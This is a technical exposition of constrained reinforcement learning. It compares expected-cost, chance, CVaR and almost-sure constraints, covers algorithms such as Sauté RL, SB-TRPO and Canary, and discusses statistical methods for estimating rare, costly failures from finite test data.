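A chance constraint can make the worst losses larger than they would be with no constraint. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) study a risk-averse investor whose wealth may fall below a set floor with probability at most ε. The best plan keeps wealth at the floor in moderately bad markets and leaves the worst markets, which have a total probability of ε, uninsured. Insurance is most expensive in those markets, and partial insurance would not help meet the constraint. The investor pays for protection in moderately bad markets partly by accepting less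 wealth in the worst ones, so the losses there are larger than an unconstrained investor's.

Basak and Shapiro then replace the limit on the probability of a shortfall below the floor with a limit on its expected size, weighted by market prices. The investor now buys some insurance even for the worst markets and loses less in them than an unconstrained investor would. In a related model, Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg find that managing risk by VaR tends to reduce market volatility but in some cases makes extreme losses more likely. A robot with limited capacity to prevent accidents could behave like the VaR investor, working hardest on accidents whose cost it can just bring below d and neglecting those it cannot.

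Sometimes allowing rare large violations brings no extra reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* describes a task in which each move to the left earns 1 unit of reward and does 1 unit of damage, and a move to the right ends the episode. With average damage limited to 5, a policy that uses only the current state moves left with probability 5/6. It exceeds 5 units of damage in about a third of episodes and reaches 25 in about 1%. A policy that counts its moves and stops after five has the same average reward and no violations. The first policy's large violations result from its lack of memory, and their 1% probability is still far below the 20% that the expected-cost limit permits at M = 25.

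### The tails of trained agents

Trained agents can also have heavy cost tails while achieving little or no return. On a box-pushing task, Tetteh and Fleming's SAC-Lagrangian agents had a return of about zero and an average cost of 8, well below the limit of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 76. CVaR at ε = 10% can be at most ten times the average, so that tenth accounted for about 95% of the total cost. On a goal-reaching task, CPO had an average cost of 19 and a worst-tenth average of 139. Its return was 2.9, compared with about 25 for the most successful algorithms.

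These violations look like failures of control rather than risks taken for higher reward. Tetteh and Fleming plotted cost over time for one agent per task, and in the worst navigation episodes, violations accumulated over long stretches.

Stronger constraints did not remove the tail on the goal-reaching task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches, including a CVaR critic and a penalty for exceeding a budget that the agent could observe. As the penalties increased, return fell toward zero, but the worst tenth still averaged above about 130. McCarthy and colleagues brought CVaR close to its limit on a similar task, but they used shorter episodes and set ε at 25% or 50%, which is a much easier target. The CVaR bound applies only to policies that satisfy the CVaR limit, and training with a CVaR penalty does not guarantee that a policy will satisfy it.

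Tetteh and Fleming found that agents controlled the tail of the cost distribution only on tasks where they could reliably produce episodes that were both safe and rewarding. All of these were speed-limit tasks, so some other difference between speed control and navigation could explain the result.

### Matching the constraint to the harm

The right constraint depends on how the harm changes once the cost exceeds d, and on who bears the harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends expected-cost methods for cumulative budgets, and chance constraints and CVaR where rare events matter. It does not specify when to use which of the latter two, although their bounds differ by a factor of M/d.

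Fuel, wear and minor repairs suit an expected-cost limit, because one episode that costs 2,500 is no worse than 25 that cost 100.

A chance constraint suits a harm that cannot get worse once the cost has crossed d, such as the loss of a lander. The limit d must be the actual point of failure, because if it is set lower as a precaution, the harm can still get worse after the cost crosses d.

CVaR is suitable when harm keeps growing past d and somebody has to absorb the bad episodes. An insurer with reserves for a bad year needs to know how much such a year costs on average, which the probability of exceeding the reserves does not measure. The tail fraction ε should match the events the reserves are meant to cover. If ε is much larger, low-cost episodes can offset catastrophic ones in the tail average.

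Some harms grow faster than the measured cost. Many people would consider one accident that kills a thousand people worse than a thousand accidents that kill one each, perhaps because a community can recover from the smaller ones. None of the three constraints reflects this difference if the cost is the number of deaths.

One remedy is to limit the average of a steeper function of cost. Armstrong and Brigo show that a limit of this kind, on an average of losses raised to a power above 1, does restrain their trader in the Black-Scholes model of option prices. For non-negative costs, requiring E[C²] ≤ d² gives

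P(C ≥ M) ≤ (d/M)².

With d = 25, the bound is 0.01% at M = 2,500 and 0.0001% at M = 25,000. It is lower than the CVaR bound for every M above 1,250, which is also where the expected-cost and chance bounds cross.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, also use the square of the cost, in a constraint on the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the episode cost:

(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)², with μ ≤ d.

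Cantelli's inequality, which bounds a tail using only the mean and variance, then guarantees that the probability of a violation is at most ε. Any policy that satisfies this constraint also satisfies the CVaR limit with the same d and ε. At M = 2,500, the constraint allows a probability of about 0.0002%, a hundredth of the CVaR bound. It also permits fewer policies. In the two-action task, the agent may take the risky action in only 0.13% of episodes, compared with 0.5% under the CVaR limit.

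### Combining limits and capping the cost

A designer can also impose an expected-cost limit and a chance constraint together, in which case the bound at each M is the lower of d/M and ε. For d = 25 and ε = 2%, the bound is 2% at M = 100 and 0.1% at M = 25,000. Combining the two constraints removes the worst weakness of each, but the CVaR limit is still stricter at both sizes.

Burzoni and colleagues set separate CVaR limits for several tail fractions, so that the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases has its own limit in addition to the one for the worst 1%. They compare two normally distributed losses, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.125 and the other with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Both have a CVaR of about 1.33 at ε = 1%, but the second can produce much larger losses. Adding a limit at ε = 0.25% distinguishes them.

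Adding a CVaR limit on a smaller tail helps only if it is tighter than what the existing limit already implies. For non-negative costs, a CVaR of at most 25 over the worst 2% of outcomes means those outcomes contribute at most 0.5 to the average cost, so the CVaR over the worst 0.1% is already at most 500. Limiting it to 100 instead reduces the maximum probability of a cost of at least M = 2,500 from 0.02% to 0.004%. Arbitrarily large costs are still allowed if their probability is low enough.

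In tests on two American stock indices from 1999 to 2020, the combined measure of Burzoni and colleagues was close to ordinary CVaR most of the time, but visibly higher during the dot-com crash, the 2008 financial crisis and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. So an additional tail limit may appear redundant until conditions become extreme.

Burzoni and colleagues also describe an alternative, loss value-at-risk, which limits the probability of exceeding each size of loss. For example, a designer could allow costs above 25 in at most 2% of episodes, costs above 2,500 in at most 0.01%, and no costs above 25,000. This amounts to a series of chance constraints, and it lets the designer set limits on the tail of the cost distribution directly instead of accepting the shape that a single average implies. *Risk measures based on target risk profiles* (2024) generalizes the approach by using different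 risk measures at different probability levels.

Only a hard cap, a cost B that no episode may exceed, rules out arbitrarily large losses. It also makes the other constraints more informative. A chance constraint alone places no limit on average cost, but if cost may exceed d = 25 with probability at most ε = 2% and the cap is B = 500, the average cannot exceed 0.98 × 25 + 0.02 × 500 = 34.5.

A cap is easiest to enforce on something the agent controls directly. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (Chen and Doerschel, 2026) imposes hard limits on a controller's inputs and a chance constraint on the system's state, which random disturbances also affect. It enforces the chance constraint through CVaR, which is easier to compute. A robot can keep its motor torque below a fixed value on every step, but it can cap its total collision cost at B only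 if it can always stop before the next collision would push the total above B.

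## Requiring that no episode breaks the limit

A designer who cannot accept any violations can require C ≤ d with probability one, which is the chance constraint with ε = 0. Researchers call this an almost-sure constraint. The limit d can still be above zero. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an electric car, which may use a full battery charge on the way to a charging station but must never need more.

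### A limit of zero

If costs cannot be negative and d = 0, the expected-cost and CVaR constraints both require that C = 0 with probability one. For E[C] ≤ 0, this is because an average of non-negative numbers can be zero only if they are all zero. CVaR is never below the average, so CVaR(C) ≤ 0 has the same effect for every ε. The chance constraint is equivalent to these two only if ε is also zero. With d = 0 and ε = 5%, it still allows costs of any size in up to 5% of episodes.

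An almost-sure constraint with a positive limit can take the same form. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* adds the remaining damage budget to the state and defines a new cost that equals 1 whenever damage occurs with no budget left. The original constraint then holds exactly when the average of this new cost is zero.

### A multiplier that never falls

An ordinary expected-cost algorithm can therefore enforce the strictest requirement in principle if the designer sets its limit to zero, but this works poorly in practice. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) points out that the Lagrange multiplier can then never decrease, because each update adds the step size times the average cost, which is never negative.

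This does no harm in the two-action task. With the step size and starting point used earlier, the first policy incurs a cost of 100, which raises λ from 0.001 to 0.011, and the agent acts safely from then on. It causes problems when the agent has to learn how to avoid costs. If early policies incur a cost of 50 per episode for 100 updates, λ rises by 0.5, which is 50 times the value needed in the two-action task, and it stays there even after the agent has learned to be careful. Wagner and colleagues say that results therefore depend heavily on the initial multiplier. A small one can permit unsafe behavior, and a large one can make the agent permanently overcautious.

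Slater's condition fails when the limit is zero, so the earlier bound on the optimal multiplier no longer applies. A finite problem still has a finite optimal multiplier, but a problem with continuous actions may not. Suppose a robot chooses a speed x between 0 and 1, for a reward of x and a cost of x². Only x = 0 meets the limit. But for any multiplier λ above 0.5, the speed that maximizes x − λx² is 1/(2λ), so the cost approaches zero as λ grows but never reaches it. At λ = 50, for example, the robot drives at 0.01.

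Learning from data collected in advance is harder too. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that no method can ensure zero violation in this setting without Slater's condition.

### Learning about danger without meeting it

An agent usually incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard. Once it stops touching hazards, it receives no penalty and may forget what it was avoiding. In *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) give this as the reason standard methods fail in Safety Gym, where agents trained with a limit of zero kept committing violations after training had converged.

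Their remedy is a safety index, computed from the distance to an obstacle and the speed of approach, that rises before contact. At every step, the policy must either reduce the index by a set amount or keep it below zero. Agents trained this way reached zero violations in all the test environments. The method assumes that the agent can measure distances and speeds, and that some action can always lower the index.

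Another approach stores information about danger separately from reward. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, learn a function that marks unsafe state-action pairs regardless of their reward. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), this function accumulates information from all past violations, so the agent does not need to repeat them.

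*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset that contains no unsafe examples. Because the agent cannot learn what is unsafe from the data alone, the method also uses a written description of the safety requirement.

### One episode with a budget of 25

Sauté RL does not use a multiplier. The policy observes the remaining budget z, as described earlier, and Sootla and colleagues also change the reward. The agent earns its normal reward while z is zero or more. Once z is negative, it receives a fixed penalty n on every step instead. In the idealized version, n is infinite.

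In this invented episode of 1,000 steps, each step inside a hazard zone costs 1 and there is no discounting.

| Steps | What the robot does | Cost | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | Reaches a goal without entering a hazard zone | 0 | 25 |
| 201–212 | Takes a shortcut through a hazard zone | 12 | 13 |
| 213–600 | Reaches two more goals safely | 0 | 13 |
| 601–610 | Takes a shortcut through a second zone | 10 | 3 |
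| 611–1,000 | Drives around a third zone, 8 steps wide | 0 | 3 |

At step 611 the robot has only 3 units of its budget left. With a full budget it could have driven through the third zone, but now the fourth step inside the zone would take z to −1, and the robot would receive the penalty on every remaining step. It therefore drives around the zone and finishes with an episode cost of 22.

Once z is negative, it stays negative, so the agent has no reason to limit further damage after a violation. A chance constraint has the same problem.

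Sootla and colleagues tested Sauté with five seeds and 100 episodes per evaluation. On a pendulum task with a budget of 30, no test episode exceeded the limit, whereas agents trained with Lagrangian methods and CPO exceeded it in some episodes. In Safety Gym, with a budget of 20, a few Sauté episodes still exceeded the limit. On a double-pendulum task, removing the budget from the state made the agent more cautious, so it left much of its budget unused and performed worse.

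The budget is a starting value, so an operator can change it after training. Agents trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 performed well when tested at budgets of 40 and 80.

### When an unsafe event is unavoidable

Sootla and colleagues prove that if the problem with an infinite penalty has an optimal policy whose expected penalty is finite, that policy satisfies the constraint with probability one and earns the most reward of any policy that does. Suppose that in 1% of episodes a falling object causes 30 units of damage whatever the robot does. Every policy then has an infinite expected penalty, so all policies tie and the theorem does not apply.

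With a finite n, the agent still has a reason to prevent avoidable violations, but it weighs them against reward. Jiang and colleagues calculate how large a finite penalty must be in a related method, which applies a penalty of λ per unit of cost in any episode whose total cost exceeds d. If the best unconstrained policy earns G more than the best policy with no violations, setting λ = G/(εd) keeps the probability of a violation at or below ε. For G = 50 and d = 25, λ is 200 for ε = 1% and 20,000 for ε = 0.01%. This penalty grows without bound as ε approaches zero.

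Very large penalties also make training harder. On the double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues found that raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes far over the limit, but some reappeared when n was 10,000 or more. They attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary cost of a step on this task was between 0 and 1.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* shows how to find the smallest limit that an agent can guarantee. The minimal budget k\* of an action is the most damage that could follow it if the agent acts as safely as possible afterward:

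k\*(s, a) = max over s′ of [damage(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k\*(s′, a′)].

The maximum covers every possible next state, and damage is 1 if the move can cause harm and 0 otherwise. The agent stays within its limit by taking only actions whose k\* is no more than its remaining budget. In the falling-object example, k\* is at least 30 from the start, so no policy can guarantee staying within a limit of 25.

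This calculation depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. The agent needs to see each one only once, but rare transitions take a long time to appear. By the paper's formula, a problem with 100 states and four actions needs about 1,430 samples of each state-action pair for 95% confidence if the rarest transition has a probability of 1%, and about 14 million if that probability is one in a million.

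### Raising the budget during training

Sauté RL does not prevent violations while the agent is learning. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) present Simmer, which starts with a small budget and gradually raises it to the real limit. They had noticed that agents with smaller budgets usually had smaller bursts of cost early in training. One version of Simmer adjusts the budget with a proportional-integral controller, and another learns when to raise or lower it.

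On the pendulum task, both versions reduced the number of training episodes that broke the limit. In Safety Gym, the researchers combined Simmer with a PID Lagrangian method that limits average cost, raising the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Returns were similar to those of the PID method alone, and costs were generally lower. There was still an initial burst of violations, which the researchers consider inevitable for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment. Simmer also needs more training data because the agent in effect learns a series of policies.

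### SB-TRPO

Wagner and colleagues' algorithm, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), is designed for a cost limit of zero. Like TRPO and CPO, it uses a trust region, a cap on how far one update can change the policy. Each update has three steps:

1. Find the largest reduction in average cost possible within the trust region.
2. Require a fraction β of that reduction. The main experiments use β = 0.75.
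3. Choose the update that gives the most reward while meeting this requirement.

If the average cost is 40 and one update could lower it to 32 at best, the update must lower it to 34 or less. The algorithm calculates one step that favors reward and another that favors safety, then mixes them with just enough weight on safety to meet this requirement.

Setting β = 1 gives CPO, which uses the whole update to reduce cost whenever it cannot meet the limit. Wagner and colleagues show the drawback in a task with two decisions. The agent can enter a second state, where one action is dangerous and the other is safe and earns a reward. CPO reduces cost partly by making the agent less likely to enter that state, and it never reverses that change. With β below 1, the agent can learn the safe action instead.

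For finite problems with exact calculations, they prove that the average cost converges to the lowest achievable level, even if that is above zero. Under the same conditions, they prove that for β below 1 the reward converges to the best available at that cost level. But the trust region also prevents an update from reducing an action's probability to exactly zero, so an agent that starts with some chance of an unsafe action keeps some chance of it after any finite number of updates.

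The experiments compared the method with ten other algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all with a cost limit of zero, using five seeds and 20 million training steps. In the table, an episode is safe only if its cost is zero, and the reward is averaged over all episodes, with the reward of each unsafe episode set to zero.

| Task | SB-TRPO: safe | SB-TRPO: reward | TRPO-Lagrangian: safe | TRPO-Lagrangian: reward | CPO: safe | CPO: reward |
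|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 99% | 7.5 | 81% | 11 | 99% | 0.96 |
| Point, push | 79% | 0.33 | 78% | −0.49 | 77% | −1.2 |
| Car, push | 71% | 0.38 | 89% | −0.19 | 93% | −1.3 |
| Point, goal | 68% | 1.6 | 79% | 0.09 | 86% | −1.3 |
| Car, goal | 66% | 1.4 | 75% | 0.23 | 82% | −0.73 |
| Hopper, speed | 100% | 860 | 60% | 72 | 100% | 880 |
| Swimmer, speed | 98% | 48 | 33% | 1.3 | 99% | −3.8 |

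SB-TRPO earned a positive reward on every task. CPO was safer on several, largely because its agents made little progress on the tasks. In videos of the car on the goal task, CPO agents avoided the area containing the goals and hazards, and the swimmer sometimes stayed in place or moved backward. But CPO matched SB-TRPO on the hopper task, and the algorithm P3O earned about twice as much reward as SB-TRPO with the swimmer, with 88% of episodes safe.

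On the two goal tasks, about a third of SB-TRPO's episodes were unsafe. The average cost over all episodes was 18, so the unsafe ones must have averaged more than 50. Although the agents were trained with a limit of zero, their average cost was not far below the usual benchmark limit of 25. Wagner and colleagues suspect that sparse costs and noisy gradient estimates are partly responsible, and recommend adding other safeguards when deploying an agent.

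In theoretical work, "zero violation" can also mean something weaker than zero unsafe episodes. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves zero violation only for the period after an initial estimation phase, during which the agent may use unsafe policies. It also measures violation for each policy as a whole, not for each episode.

### Is zero the right limit?

Wagner and colleagues argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, so a positive limit permits some harm. They also object to limits chosen to make training work. The cost that agents had to incur to learn ranged from well below 1 on the speed and circling tasks to about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, and it varied with the algorithm and the network.

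Their tests with a limit of 15 support part of this argument. On the circling task, TRPO-Lagrangian's share of safe episodes fell from 81% to 44%, and its reward, counted as in the table, fell from 11 to 6.8. With the swimmer, CPO's share of safe episodes fell from 99% to 0.1%. The allowance made these agents much less safe without improving their reward.

On the point robot's goal task, raising the limit from 0 to 15 increased the reward of C-TRPO, a variant of CPO, from −2.2 to 1.2, but reduced its share of safe episodes from 88% to 66%. SB-TRPO, with a target of zero, had 68% safe episodes and a reward of 1.6. It was therefore unsafe about as often as C-TRPO with a limit of 15. Setting the limit to zero does not determine how much harm a designer accepts by deploying the agent.

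A true requirement of zero can also rule out every useful policy, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that almost-sure constraints are too restrictive for some applications. Suppose the safe action in the two-action task scratches the robot's paint in one episode in a million, at a cost of 1, and the robot can also stand down for no reward or cost. With a limit of zero, standing down is the only feasible policy. Few designers would want that, and if the robot's job were to deliver medicine, standing down would cause harm that is not included in the cost function.

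The case for requiring zero violations is strongest where an agent can do its job without ever incurring the cost, as the hopper did under its speed limit. On tasks like the goal task, where no tested method came close to zero violations, a designer can decline to deploy the agent or add other safeguards. Otherwise, the designer is accepting some probability of harm and should disclose it so that the people exposed can object.

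## Estimating rare, costly violations from finite data

A designer has to estimate a policy's probability of harm before disclosing it. Algorithms also use estimates to enforce every constraint, because E[C], P(C > d) and CVaR(C) are properties of the full distribution of episode costs and an algorithm has only a finite number of episodes. It estimates them with the average cost, the fraction of episodes that cost more than d, and the average cost of the worst few episodes, respectively.

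Suppose a policy costs 10 in an ordinary episode and 1,000,000 in one episode out of 10,000. The rare event adds 100 to the true average, which is therefore about 110, far above a limit of 25. But the probability that a batch of 1,000 episodes contains no such event is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. In those batches, the measured average is exactly 10, and the policy appears to meet the limit. In most of the others, one event raises the measured average to about 1,010. The estimate is unbiased, but no batch of this size can give a value near 110.

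The cost of an episode has a standard deviation of about 10,000 here, so reducing the standard error of the average to 10 takes a million episodes. With training batches of 13 episodes, as in the earlier Safety Gym example, the event appears in roughly one update out of 770. In all the other updates, the multiplier falls or stays at zero.

### What a test without failures establishes

If each of n independent episodes fails with probability p, the probability of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. A test without failures rules out, with 95% confidence, every p for which this probability is below 5%. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the "rule of three":

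p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, which is 30 times the true rate in the example. If each failure costs 1,000,000, that rate would add 3,000 to the average cost. An evaluator needs 120,000 episodes without a failure to show that such failures add at most 25 to the average cost.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) gives the example of a carmaker for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show that such accidents happen less than once per 100 million miles, the company must test the car for at least that distance. Driving 100 million miles without an at-fault accident gives only 63% confidence that the rate is low enough, and reaching 95% confidence takes about 300 million miles without one.

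A test for a chance constraint can allow some violations. With ε = 2%, 149 episodes without a violation are enough for 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below the limit, but a policy with a true rate of 1% passes that test only 22% of the time. In a test of 1,000 episodes, the evaluator can accept up to 12 violations at the same confidence, and the same policy passes about 79% of the time. An agent that has settled at the 2% limit will nearly always fail either test.

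These calculations assume that the policy stays fixed and that the test conditions match those the agent will meet in use. The next section covers what happens when the conditions differ.

### Bounds on an average and on CVaR

To calculate an upper bound on the average cost from a batch of episodes, an evaluator must assume a cap on the cost of an episode or a limit on how heavy the tail is. Without such an assumption, the true distribution could include an event too rare to appear in the batch and costly enough to push the average above the bound. The rule of three needs no assumption about the size of costs because it depends only on whether each episode fails.

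If episode costs lie between 0 and B, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence,

E[C] ≤ sample average + B·√(ln 20 / (2n)).

In Safety Gym, B is 1,000, so with 1,000 test episodes the margin is about 39, more than the usual limit of 25. Reducing the margin to 5 takes about 60,000 episodes. Hoeffding's inequality ignores how much the measured costs vary, so other bounds can be tighter. If all 1,000 episodes have zero cost, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of episodes have a nonzero cost, so the average is at most 3.

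CVaR is harder to bound. At ε = 2%, the estimate from 1,000 episodes is the average cost of the 20 costliest episodes. The threshold formula divides the average excess over η by ε, which multiplies any error in that average by 50. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the excess over a fixed η gives a margin of about 1,900, which is useless when no episode can cost more than 1,000. Sharper CVaR bounds exist, but they also need a cap on cost or an assumption about the tail.

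Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible continuations from each state. They assume that each step costs between 0 and 1. The number of visits a state needs grows as 1/ε². For ε = 2%, their formula requires about 3.7 million visits to estimate CVaR to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The formula doesn't account for episode length, so tasks whose total cost can far exceed 1 probably need more visits. A second version of their algorithm adds to the estimated CVaR a safety margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits.

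The same problem affects a learned critic. The error bound by Keswani and colleagues, described earlier, depends on how far the critic's quantiles are from the true ones. If the training data lack the rare event, this error can be large even when the training loss is low.

### Cantelli's inequality

Tangri and Calliess's algorithm, Canary, enforces a chance constraint through Cantelli's inequality. It uses the mean and variance of cost across all episodes, so it doesn't have to rely on the worst few.

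Let μ be the average episode cost and σ its standard deviation. If C exceeds μ by at least t, then (C − μ + u)² is at least (t + u)² for any u ≥ 0. Applying Markov's inequality to this square gives

P(C ≥ μ + t) ≤ (σ² + u²)/(t + u)².

The right-hand side is smallest at u = σ²/t, which gives Cantelli's inequality:

P(C ≥ μ + t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²).

Setting t = d − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives the constraint introduced earlier. With ε = 2%, the limit d must be at least seven standard deviations above the mean cost. If costs were normally distributed, about two would be enough. Some distributions reach Cantelli's bound exactly, so no bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter.

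To estimate the variance of the total cost C, Canary needs the average of C². It can learn this average step by step if the policy observes y, the cost so far. A step with cost c raises the square of the running total by c² + 2yc, so Canary treats this amount as a second cost. It then updates the policy with an extension of CPO.

Tangri and Calliess compare estimators by their relative variance, which is the variance of the estimate divided by the square of the quantity it estimates. Here p is the true probability of a violation, f is the share of episodes with any cost, and N is the number of episodes in a batch. The last column uses p = 1%, ε = 2% and f = 100%.

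| Estimator | Episodes that contribute | Relative variance, up to a constant | Contributing episodes out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Cost above d | 1/(pN) | 10 |
| CVaR | Cost above VaR | 1/(εN) | 20 |
| Cantelli | Any cost | 1/(fN) | 1,000 |

As the permitted risk shrinks, estimates of the chance and CVaR constraints become noisier. The expected-cost estimate does not, provided that most episodes have some cost. The same error rates apply to the estimated constraints and their gradients, and measurements on one of the test tasks were consistent with these rates.

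The proof assumes non-negative costs, a constraint value that is not too close to zero, and terms in the Cantelli formula that do not nearly cancel. It also assumes that costs among the contributing episodes do not vary too widely relative to their average. This last assumption rules out the kind of event in the opening example, where the average squared cost is about 8,300 times the square of the average cost. Canary makes better use of the costs in a batch, but it cannot detect a catastrophe that the batch does not contain. In the example, nine out of ten batches of 1,000 episodes contain only costs of 10, so the measured variance is zero and the policy seems to satisfy the Cantelli constraint easily, even though the true standard deviation of its cost is 10,000.

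### The Canary experiments

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three simulated tasks with ε = 2% and 30 seeds:

- **EcoAnt:** a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery. The cost is the energy it uses, with d = 150.
- **PointGoal:** a robot moves to a target around hazards, with d = 100.
- **IcyLake:** an agent crosses a grid of 16 tiles. Each visit to an icy tile costs 1, with d = 5.5.

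The comparison includes unconstrained PPO, CPO with an indicator cost, and two methods with CVaR constraints, Ying and colleagues' CPPO and CVaR-CPO. Violation rates and rewards are averages over the second half of training. A seed counts as safe if its average violation rate is at most 2%.

| Task | Method | Violation rate | Safe seeds | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
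| EcoAnt | PPO | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | PPO | 30.8% | 0% | 1.0 |
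| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CPPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.0 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, but it earned about a third less reward than CVaR-CPO on EcoAnt and PointGoal and 28% less on IcyLake. On PointGoal, the reward difference is within the noise, and both methods had the same share of safe seeds. On EcoAnt, Canary used only a tenth of the permitted risk and earned 60% less reward than CPO, which exceeded the limit by one percentage point.

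CPPO's poor results do not seem to come from bad settings. It was the only method whose settings the researchers chose by search, and on IcyLake all 12 combinations they tried had violation rates between 32% and 37%.

On EcoAnt and PointGoal, no seed satisfied the Cantelli constraint on average over the second half of training. The constraint requires the limit to be at least seven standard deviations above the average cost, which guarantees a violation rate of at most 2%. The limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the average on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, so Cantelli's inequality allows violation rates of up to 2.6% and 3.8%. The actual rates were lower, and the policies mostly safe, because the real cost distributions were not the worst case for the inequality.

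The same distances show the danger of assuming a normal distribution, as one version of WCSAC does. A normal distribution would put the violation rate at about one in a billion on EcoAnt and one in ten million on PointGoal. The actual rates were about two million times higher on EcoAnt and 30,000 times higher on PointGoal.

### Extrapolating from moderately bad episodes

Extreme value theory offers a middle way between assuming a normal distribution and assuming nothing. For a wide class of distributions, the excess over a high threshold u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

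P(C − u > y | C > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ).

Here s sets the scale and ξ the shape. At ξ = 0 the tail is exponential, and a larger ξ makes it heavier. The evaluator fits both numbers to the episodes above u and extends the curve to costs that no episode has reached. If ξ is below 1, the average excess is finite, and for a tail fraction ε smaller than P(C > u),

CVaR ≈ u + s/(1 − ξ)·[1 + (k^ξ − 1)/ξ], where k = P(C > u)/ε.

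The result depends heavily on ξ. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 episodes cost more than 100, that s is 50, and that the evaluator wants the CVaR at ε = 0.1%, which would otherwise be estimated from a single episode. The formula gives about 346 if ξ is 0, 533 if it is 0.2 and 971 if it is 0.4. With only 50 episodes above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14 to 0.2, so the data can hardly distinguish 0.2 from 0 or 0.4. Lowering u brings in more episodes but makes the Pareto approximation less accurate.

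*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) uses this estimate to train policies that minimize CVaR. In simulations that included hedging financial options, this approach could outperform training on the measured CVaR, which did quite poorly when tail observations were scarce. The method had to re-estimate the risk separately for every policy parameter, so it worked only for small policies.

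*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) removes this restriction by differentiating the estimate directly, which makes it practical for neural networks. Its curve-fitting method requires ξ below 1/2. If a statistical test rejects the Pareto shape at every candidate threshold, the algorithm uses the measured CVaR instead. In the paper's hedging experiments, the two kinds of training gave similar behavior in normal markets, but the extreme-value version had lower losses in extreme scenarios.

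*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to constrained agents by limiting an extreme quantile of the fitted cost distribution. Gao, Zhou and colleagues report far fewer violations during training than with other methods, at competitive rewards. But they set the threshold at the average cost, where the theory gives little reason to expect a Pareto shape. To get more data, they also reuse episodes from earlier policies and multiply each cost by a correction factor. This preserves the average but can change the shape of the distribution, and the fit depends on that shape.

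A curve fitted to ordinary episodes cannot predict an event with a different cause. In the opening example, every ordinary episode costs 10, so data from those episodes don't show that a cost of 1,000,000 is possible.

### Testing where failures are likely

An evaluator who can control the test conditions can use importance sampling, which means testing more often in conditions where failures are likely and then reweighting the results to match real use. Suppose a self-driving car fails only on icy roads, which make up 0.1% of driving, and fails there in 10% of episodes. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary test episodes would contain 0.1 failures on average. If half of the test episodes take place on ice, about 50 fail. Ice is 500 times as common in the test as in real driving, so each failure gets a weight of 1/500, and the estimated failure rate is (50 × 1/500) / 1,000, or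 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 14% of this rate. Ordinary testing would need more than 500,000 episodes for the same precision.

The estimate is correct on average if the test includes every condition in which the agent can fail. If the test never includes fog, it misses all failures in fog. If it includes fog much less often than real driving does, most tests miss those failures, and a few greatly overstate them.

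The evaluator also has to know where failures are likely, which is difficult when the agent rarely fails. Uesato and colleagues train a network on data from earlier versions of the agent, which fail more often. The network predicts the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. To search for a failure, they draw many starting conditions and run the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, they use importance sampling, choosing each condition with probability proportional to its natural frequency times the square root of its predicted risk.

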